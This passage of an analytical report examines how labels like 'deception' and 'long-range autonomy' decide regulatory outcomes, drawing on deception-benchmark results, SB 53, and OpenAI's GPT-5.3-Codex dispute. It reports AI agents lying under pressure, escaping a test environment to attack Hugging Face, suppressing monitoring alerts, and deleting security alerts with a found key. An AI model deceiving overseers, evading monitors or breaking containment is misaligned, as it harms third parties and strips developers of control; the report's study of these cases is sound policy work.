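| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1 → 78.4 | 7.2 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5 → 45.5 | 11.1 → 27.3 | 5.5 → 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 → 66.6 | 13.2 → 28.0 | 54.7 → 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1 → 36.2 | 22.2 → 68.1 | 53.1 → 78.6 |
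| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |

Every model deceived more often under inducement, in every kind of task. The average rise was about 42 percentage points for tool use, 28 for coding and 56 for long-running work.

The order of the models changed too. In neutral long-running work, Grok 4.5 had a deception rate of 3.1%, compared with 58.3% for Claude Opus 5. Under inducement, Grok deceived in nearly every task and Opus in 83.3%. A company policy that blocked any model above 50% would have blocked only Opus on the neutral tasks, but both models on the induced ones. With a 90% cut-off on the induced tasks, it would have blocked only Grok. All three versions of the policy could truthfully cite the same benchmark under the heading "deception".

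The neutral rate describes how a model behaves when little depends on the answer, and the induced rate describes how it behaves under conditions the researchers chose, so neither is the model's "true" propensity. Predicting behaviour in a hospital would require knowing how often hospital work puts an agent under that sort of pressure.

Another AI model, Claude Fable 5, judged whether each agent had deceived. On 100 cases that volunteers also judged, it agreed with their combined verdict 97% of the time. Most disagreements involved subtle concealment, which the AI judge flagged more readily. A 3% error rate hardly matters for a jump from 3.1% to 99.6%, but it could account for all of GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5%. There is no obvious sign that the judge favoured other Claude models, since Claude Opus 5 had the highest neutral rate in long-running work.

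The benchmark measures misrepresentation more directly than goal-directedness, which its definition also requires. The agent receives the relevant facts, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for a false report. But the judge decides only whether the report misrepresents those facts, so goal-directedness has to be inferred. The paired design gives that inference some support, because something in the added pressure must have changed the agent's behaviour. The conflict condition is the hardest to interpret, because an agent told to preserve a department's original conclusion may be trying to mislead whoever reads the file or may just be doing what the department asked.

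### Reflexes, role-play and beliefs

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this kind of ambiguity is common. They want to build detectors that identify strategic deception, perhaps by examining a model's internal workings. To check a detector, they need examples that are definitely deceptive or definitely honest, and they conclude that researchers don't yet have enough such examples, for three reasons.

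Deceptive behaviour can be a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may understand what its owner will believe, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. A tester could check DecepEval's agents in a similar way, by keeping the pressure the same but telling the agent that its supervisor already knows the file is missing. An agent that lied in order to mislead would have little reason to keep lying, while one that had learned to write success messages under pressure would probably continue.

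Role-play causes the second problem. Researchers have often found it difficult to get a model's default helpful persona to deceive, so they put the model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether the model is then trying to mislead someone or playing the part it thinks it has been given.

Which answers count as dishonest already matters for company policy. MASK is a benchmark of about 1,500 cases that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. xAI uses MASK in its safety framework, and the August 2025 version made a dishonesty rate below 50% a condition of deployment. Suppose a model gave dishonest answers in 780 of 1,500 cases, or 52%. If reviewers decided that 60 of those answers were harmless role-play, the rate would fall to 48% and the model would meet the condition.

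The third problem is that a prompt may change what a model believes. When asked neutrally, a model might say that a certain heater is unsafe. If the manufacturer's instructions then describe the heater as fully repaired, the model might tell a customer that it is safe. A scorer who compares the two answers would record a lie, even if the model believed the instructions and so answered honestly both times.

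Smith and colleagues examine several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, without trying to prove intent. They could also read the model's written reasoning, deliberately train models to deceive, or collect cases from real use. Smith and colleagues consider each approach valuable but insufficient. For instance, reading the reasoning works for current models but may not be a complete solution for later ones.

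The criticism applies most strongly to the labelling of single cases. MASK is designed to measure a model's overall tendency to lie, and an average can be informative even if some cases are doubtful. Comparing two models on the same cases is safer still. But a legal duty to report an incident depends on a single case.

### Google DeepMind's three names

Google DeepMind gradually moved away from the word "deception" in its Frontier Safety Framework. In February 2025, version 2 added a section on "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google called the capability levels in that section "instrumental reasoning" and defined them by two abilities, situational awareness (working out and using details of the setting in which the model runs) and stealth (getting around basic oversight).

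The next version, in September 2025, put the instrumental reasoning levels under the broader subject of misalignment. By April 2026, version 3.1 had a level named after the two abilities, "stealth and situational awareness".

Google's term therefore referred first to a motive, then to a general ability, and then to two specific abilities that had been in the definition from the start. The term changed much more than what testers had to look for, whereas the Code kept the term "loss of control" but broadened its meaning. An auditor who searched Google's 2026 framework only for "deceptive alignment" might wrongly conclude that Google had dropped the subject.

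The latest name seems the best match for the tests. Testers can check whether a model can evade a monitor without determining its motives, which avoids most of the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe. However, a low stealth score is not evidence of honesty, because a model that lies to its users constantly but clumsily could also score low. Google's separate assessment of propensities still has to address motives.

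### SB 53's clause on deceptive techniques

California's SB 53 includes deception among the critical safety incidents that a developer must report. An incident qualifies only if a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

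The statute does not define "deceptive techniques". On the most natural reading, the phrase "to subvert" requires some purpose, so a model that wrote a false log entry by mistake would not trigger the clause. On that reading, the clause is closer to strategic deception than to the Code's definition. A court could instead look only at the effect on the developer's monitoring, which would be easier to prove than purpose and cover many more incidents.

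The exception for evaluations presumably exists so that developers can test for deception freely. Without it, developers might have to report every test in which a model misbehaved, so a company that ran a hundred such tests could have more to report than one that ran none.

A test's label could affect whether the exception applies. If a model falsifies its activity log during a test meant to find out whether it tampers with logs, the exception applies. The developer may have to report the same behaviour if the test was meant to find out whether the model can repair a database. A developer that described all its tests as "evaluations of capability, deception and oversight" could try to claim the exception for nearly everything. The word "designed" suggests that a court would consider how the testers built the test, not just its title, so a test plan dated before the run would be the best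 evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents using experimental models escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to leave the test or break into another company.

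The incident became an early test of California's law. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). Two weeks later, OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

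Legal commentators were less certain than Snow. LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting under SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says the incident was reportable in Europe, and OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office, but the paper warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Part of the difference may be that the Code requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, so nobody has to decide whether a model deceived anyone.

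### What the clause would require

Three of SB 53's four types of incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported any of these at Hugging Face. That leaves the clause on deceptive techniques. This section gives one reading of how its conditions apply, and no court has ruled on it.

To count as frontier models under SB 53, the models must have exceeded the law's threshold for training compute. They were experimental, and only OpenAI's records could establish whether they exceeded it.

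The use of deceptive techniques against the developer is probably the weakest point in the case. Escaping from a flawed test environment seems closer to exploiting a weakness than to deceiving someone. OpenAI said that its AI used stolen credentials, which is closer to deception, but the target was Hugging Face, and the clause covers only deception of the developer. Evidence that agents disguised their activity from OpenAI's own monitors would make the case much stronger.

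*Subverting controls or monitoring.* This condition seems easier to meet. In an August report, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure. METR, which investigated independently, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. That aim would not take the incident outside the clause, because a model can subvert controls on purpose as a step towards something else.

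*Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* The agents were in an evaluation designed to measure hacking. If "this behaviour" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test is a test of getting past controls and is meant to elicit some escape attempts. The narrower reading seems better, because the test gave the agents targets to attack and OpenAI's containment was not one of them.

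*Materially increased catastrophic risk.* The harm to Hugging Face was far smaller than the harm described in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. But the clause concerns risk rather than actual harm, and the definition covers unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack for days without the company running them noticing, which is some evidence of such a risk. The counterargument is that agents looking for information about a test are very different from agents that could cause a catastrophe.

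Snow's word "threshold" could refer to this last condition, to the absence of deaths and injuries, or to both. If it refers to the last condition, the outcome depended on an official's judgement about risk, and neither the test's name nor its score determined it.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. Xinhua lists the same two grounds and a requested penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below the maximum under SB 53.

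The suit therefore makes no separate claim under SB 53, but it may still rely on SB 53 indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff borrow violations of other statutes, so the state could argue that OpenAI competed unfairly by breaking SB 53. An auditor would have to check the numbered causes of action for such an argument. The introduction alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. This allegation resembles SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks, but the introduction uses it to support the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

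The state uses the word "deceptive" for both the models and the company. According to the complaint, the models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. The legal claim rests on those promises, so Bonta could win on this point without proving that any model deceived anyone. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to mislead the public and do not require proof of intent. This test is much closer to the Code's definition of deception than to the one Smith and colleagues use.

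OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

A different event in the complaint fits SB 53's clause better than the attack on Hugging Face. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that its internally deployed agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The monitoring belonged to the developer, and if the agents were doing ordinary work at the time, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the models were frontier models, that the agents did this deceptively, and that it materially increased catastrophic risk. Switching off an alert to hide later actions is different from switching it off because it kept interrupting a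 job.

The public record does not show which of these happened. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, but outsiders can hardly report deception that only the developer's logs would reveal.

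## Testing whether the label or the measurement settled the outcome

Even when a duty, a label and a set of tasks fit together well, the outcome may have depended on the label. An auditor can investigate this by removing the label while keeping the tasks and scores (the name-removal test), or by replacing the tasks under the same label (the task-swap test).

### Removing the name

In the name-removal test, the auditor describes the tasks and scores without the label, removes the label from the threshold's wording, and asks whether the threshold still applies. In the invented case, the threshold describes a model that can carry out substantial projects unsupervised. A reader who learns only that a model completed 14 of 20 programming jobs, each in under an hour, might well doubt that the threshold applies. If readers connect the two only when both documents have the heading "autonomy", the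 duty depends on the label.

An auditor who knows the label can't easily forget it, so it is better to ask people who have not seen it. Ten specialists could judge the case, five with the label and five without. If all five who saw the label thought the model had met the threshold, but only one of the others did, the label probably influenced them. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided in that direction about 2% of the time.

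Some rules contain little more than the name. For example, Annex XIII of the AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy without defining it, so deleting the word "autonomy" leaves nothing to compare with the evaluation's tasks. The outcome then depends on what officials take the word to mean.

### Swapping the tasks

In the task-swap test, the auditor finds a second set of tasks that specialists accept under the same name, runs both sets on the same models, and counts the models for which the duty changes. Suppose ten models take two accepted tests of autonomy. Six exceed the threshold on set A and three on set B, but only two exceed it on both, so the duty changes for five models depending on which set is used.

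| | Over on set B | Under on set B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over on set A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Under on set A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Five outcomes change, four in one direction and one in the other. The two sets agree on the other five models, which may sound like moderate agreement. But two unrelated tests that put six and three models over the line would agree on 46% of models on average (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

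*κ = (0.50 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.07*

A kappa of 0.07 means agreement was barely better than chance. With only ten models, the estimate is also very imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.65. The count of five changes is more useful to a regulator, because each one affects whether a company would have had to adopt a safeguard.

Kappa can also mislead when few models are near the line. If two tests each flagged 2 models out of 100, with no overlap, kappa would be slightly below zero even though both tests gave the same outcome for the other 96.

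The auditor should then find out whether the tasks or the cut-offs caused the changes. Set A flags twice as many models as set B, so at least three outcomes would differ even if both sets ranked the models identically. The auditor can check this by lowering set B's cut-off until it also flags six models. If set A had already flagged the three newly flagged models, only two outcomes still differ and kappa rises to 0.58, which means the original disagreement came mostly from the cut-offs. If set A had flagged none of the three, eight outcomes would differ, and the two sets would be measuring very different things under one name.

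### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes a weaker claim: "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold." OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

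The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, and that California's SB 53 made the framework binding. These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

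The argument is about one row of a table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI had called for protections against misalignment, at its High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment". That entry doesn't mention autonomy, but a passage in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". According to that passage, a model with both capabilities could get past sandboxing or monitoring and so compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

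In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that this wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, a category it had split off from "model autonomy" in 2025. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the long-range autonomy required. It also acknowledged, "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy", and said it had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the result had been confirmed by expert judgement, including that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that recommends which safeguards a model needs.

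So the dispute involves a question about wording and a question about the model.

| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has it |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Both capabilities are necessary | Safeguards not required | Safeguards required |

OpenAI avoids the requirement only if it is right on both questions. The Midas Project disputed OpenAI on both, though being right on either one would be enough. It said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

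To establish a violation of SB 53, the state would also have to prove that the Preparedness Framework was the document the statute required OpenAI to follow, that OpenAI had deployed the model internally on a large scale, and that a rating given as a precaution counts as a rating. The last point is fairly easy to prove because OpenAI wrote in its card that the launch activates the High safeguards, which it called "a necessary precaution."

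It would also have to show that OpenAI's existing measures fell short. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of Codex, but the monitoring reviewed activity afterwards and could not block it. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, the document its framework uses to show that protections are sufficient.

### Was the wording ambiguous?

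Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

The structure of the table supports them. OpenAI put limits on safeguards in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", and could have added "with long-range autonomy" there. A separate table lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row also depended on autonomy, the row would add little to that response.

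But OpenAI's reading has some basis. The column's heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only risk in the row that involves a misaligned model mentions long-range autonomy. The framework also tells staff to select safeguards by first identifying plausible ways harm could occur. If a model can't act alone for long enough to cause the harm, it is reasonable to question whether the safeguards would serve a purpose.

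The best evidence of ambiguity predates the dispute. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". The post criticises OpenAI heavily, so sympathy for the company is unlikely to explain its uncertainty.

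The framework's wording still seems to support the critics' reading somewhat better. The 2025 post also weakens OpenAI's excuse, because a reader had publicly pointed out the problem ten months before the company said it had noticed it. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, but instead it explained what it had meant in the system card for the model whose safeguards were in question.

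Even on the stricter reading, OpenAI might not have needed many new protections. It could have argued in a safeguards report, as its framework allows, that the model lacked autonomous capability. The main difference is that OpenAI would then have had to show that the model lacked this capability, whereas its own reading let it proceed because it had no evidence that the model had it.

### Removing "long-range autonomy"

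When the name-removal test is applied to the two labels in the dispute, their descriptions overlap heavily. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, all the steps needed to make a "High" threat such as a cyberattack happen, including social engineering where necessary. A model can rate High in cybersecurity by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". A model that can run a whole attack on a well-protected network by itself can presumably carry out a long sequence of actions without direction.

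The overlap isn't complete, because a model can also count as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, which need not take many steps. But OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out either route to High for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate whole attacks, it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

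OpenAI seems to have used a different burden of proof for each label. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. If its staff had thought the model had a 30% chance of having each capability, these standards would still have given it the first label and withheld the second. The difference would then come from the burden of proof rather than from the scores or the names.

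The card also contains evidence about autonomy under other headings. In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored security alerts, deleted the alerts and completed the task. This resembles the risk described in the framework of models getting past monitoring, although the testers had asked the model to attack the network. After the testers closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods without success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber problems over tens of hours. In the cybersecurity section, OpenAI describes the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".

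Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model was much better at sabotaging machine-learning work than earlier models. Its average best-of-ten score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these. However, the tasks were short, and the testers told the model to commit sabotage and did not test whether it could avoid detection under realistic monitoring.

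Other results favour OpenAI. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular gave it. In Irregular's other challenges, the model often gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. OpenAI's monitoring suggested the model had little tendency towards misalignment.

A reasonable expert could conclude from this evidence that the model fell short of long-range autonomy. But OpenAI published neither a cut-off nor an explanation of how it weighed the evidence. No proxy score counted as a pass or a fail, so the scores alone can't have determined the outcome. On the public record, the outcome depended on how OpenAI interpreted one table row and then on its experts' judgement.

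### Swapping the cybersecurity tests

Test scores supported the High rating in cybersecurity more firmly. OpenAI used three tests as "canaries", or early warnings: professional hacking puzzles, a benchmark of web application flaws called CVE-Bench, and simulated networks called Cyber Range. It considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

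The name-removal test gives a reassuring result here. A reader who learned that a model had broken into 12 of 15 simulated networks would connect that result to a threshold about automating attacks without seeing the word "cybersecurity". The networks had no active defenders, so the tests fit the threshold's words "reasonably hardened targets" only loosely, but OpenAI gives this as a reason the canaries can't prove High capability.

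Swapping the tasks is a more informative test. Four of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios were new in February. The table compares results on all 15 scenarios, on the 11 older ones and on CyScenarioBench for GPT-5.3-Codex and for GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose figures OpenAI published a month later.

| Model | All 15 Cyber Range scenarios | 11 older scenarios | CyScenarioBench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
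| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 60% | 82% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47% | 64% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% | 73% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 91% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73% | 91% | 5 of 11 |

OpenAI doesn't publish the cut-off for Cyber Range. If it were 75%, only GPT-5.3-Codex would pass when scored on all 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.4 would also pass when scored on only the older ones. OpenAI had good reasons to add harder scenarios, but doing so could change which models pass a fixed cut-off.

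CyScenarioBench reverses the order of the last two models. Like Cyber Range, it is meant to show whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack. If OpenAI had required a model to solve at least one CyScenarioBench challenge, GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed that canary. OpenAI might then not have treated it as High, in which case the argument over misalignment safeguards would not have arisen in February.

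This suggests but does not prove that the choice of tasks mattered. The two tests use different measures of success. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still pass about 81% of the time. Irregular may also have used different set-ups for the two models. Anyone who proposes CyScenarioBench now already knows the scores, which breaks the rule that specialists should justify a set of tasks in advance.

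OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High level because it lacked "operational consistency", the skill OpenAI associates with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. If the older model missed the High level because of its CVE-Bench score, the cut-off must lie between the two scores. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of the 102 attempts, and each score has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. OpenAI may have meant a broader kind of consistency, since the newer model also did much better on Cyber Range. But an auditor should ask for the cut-off, because chance could easily have decided a result that close.

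### What happened after February

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The introduction to the state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. On the public record, no regulator has accepted or rejected OpenAI's reading of the table. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

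OpenAI kept the precautionary approach in its later system cards. It treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity, again because it could not rule out the capability. The GPT-5.5 card has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment, the same heading under which the disputed note had appeared. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI treated all three models as High in cybersecurity but said none reached its highest level.

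The framework's legal status may also have changed. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding through SB 53. In July, Nolan (2026) called the same framework voluntary in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. Between the two articles, OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, so a similar dispute about a model released after May would probably start with that document.

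The Hugging Face attack in July made the disputed wording less important. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and they reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the attacking model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. If he was right about the autonomy, both readings of the table required safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The attack is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, though, because the later models were more capable.

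In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not monitored every internal run in which a model used tools. It had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is "of Sol capability or higher". When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

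This trigger compares a model with an existing one, so nobody has to decide whether the model has "long-range autonomy". That probably makes it easier to apply inside the company. Outsiders would still need to know which measure of capability OpenAI uses for the comparison, because whether GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 scores higher depends on the test. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its training and deployment safeguards together.

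### When experts decide

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, experts have the final say over capability levels. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds" that are set in advance. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI says the decision "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards.

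The auditor should look for cases in which experts departed from the scores, because a formal right to use judgement doesn't show that judgement changed anything. In cybersecurity, the published cases all follow the scores. Earlier models missed at least one canary threshold and did not receive the High rating, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 passed all three and received it. The public record doesn't show whether experts considered other evidence each time and agreed with the tests, or simply adopted the test results.

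A precautionary rating depends on both a measurement and a decision about who bears the burden of proof. The canary results meant that OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, and the company then chose to treat that doubt as a reason for safeguards. Someone also had to choose the canaries and their cut-offs. Once those choices were made, the rating followed almost mechanically from the results, so judgement alone did not settle it.

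On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It required its strictest security for work with Astra and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. The monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. After further tests, it concluded on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold.

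OpenAI did not apply precaution equally at each level. For High, it activated the safeguards associated with that rating, except the disputed ones. For Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. While Astra's status was uncertain, OpenAI slowed down and paused some work but let other training continue under stricter controls. That may have been a sensible response to incomplete evidence, but it also means that "may be Critical" and "is Critical" could have different consequences, which might give a company a reason to remain uncertain.

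Anthropic had a similar difficulty. When it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the science of evaluation was not good enough to tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

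Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway in such cases, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading governments and other companies to act. A precautionary rating can justify safeguards on a company's own model, but it is much less likely to convince a competitor to slow down.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for the change. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but his account is a good reason to distrust a framework in which experts can overrule high scores without publishing their reasons. The pressure is presumably weaker when a rating only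 requires monitoring and restricted access, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, than when it could halt development.

Precautionary ratings may also become rarer if they create legal duties. A company that rates a model High "to be safe" could be accused of breaking the promises attached to that level. It would face less legal risk by calling the evidence inconclusive and giving no rating. Regulators could reduce this problem by stating that safeguards adopted under uncertainty count in a company's favour.

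### Broad wording and precise wording

Broad wording can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and a company can't easily avoid it by adjusting a score. But it also lets the company dispute whether a model meets the definition. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin and Johnston thought the models had probably reached OpenAI's Critical level, which one reading of the text supports. But Johnston conceded that OpenAI might be able to dispute this. The definition mentions previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones in the attack were severe enough.

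Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said it had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

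The name-removal test also works for model names. With the name "Gemini 3 Pro" removed, the auditor sees a system whose score more than doubled, which looks like a material increase. One benchmark isn't a test of danger, so the increase would not show that Deep Think was unsafe. But it would be a strong reason to publish new results instead of relying on the old model's.

Precise wording makes a breach easier to see. A week after xAI adopted a 50% limit on dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. This argument used a product label to exempt the model from a numerical rule. If an auditor removes the words "coding model" and keeps the score, the model is over the limit.

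xAI's next example shows a different weakness. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The figure may be an honest result, but a company that knows the exact limit can keep adjusting a model until it passes, without making it much more honest in situations the benchmark doesn't cover. A precise rule is therefore only as good as its tasks, and companies have a reason to aim for those tasks.

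The best arrangement probably combines broad text that describes the danger with a published list of tests that sets a minimum. Experts could rate a model as more dangerous than its scores suggest, but would need to publish a reason before rating it as less dangerous. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, but it would also have needed a published test of long-range autonomy or a written explanation of why its experts were confident without one.

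### Should companies share thresholds?

Common thresholds would prevent two companies from attaching very different consequences to the same label. They would also make it harder for a company to reinterpret its own text just before a release. Gallagher uses financial accounting as a model. In the United States, an independent board of specialists writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies don't write the rules that auditors apply to them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them.

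Dean Ball makes a good argument for waiting. He says the flexibility of SB 53 may be a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. If its own specialists could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold they had written, a legislature is unlikely to do better with a fixed number.

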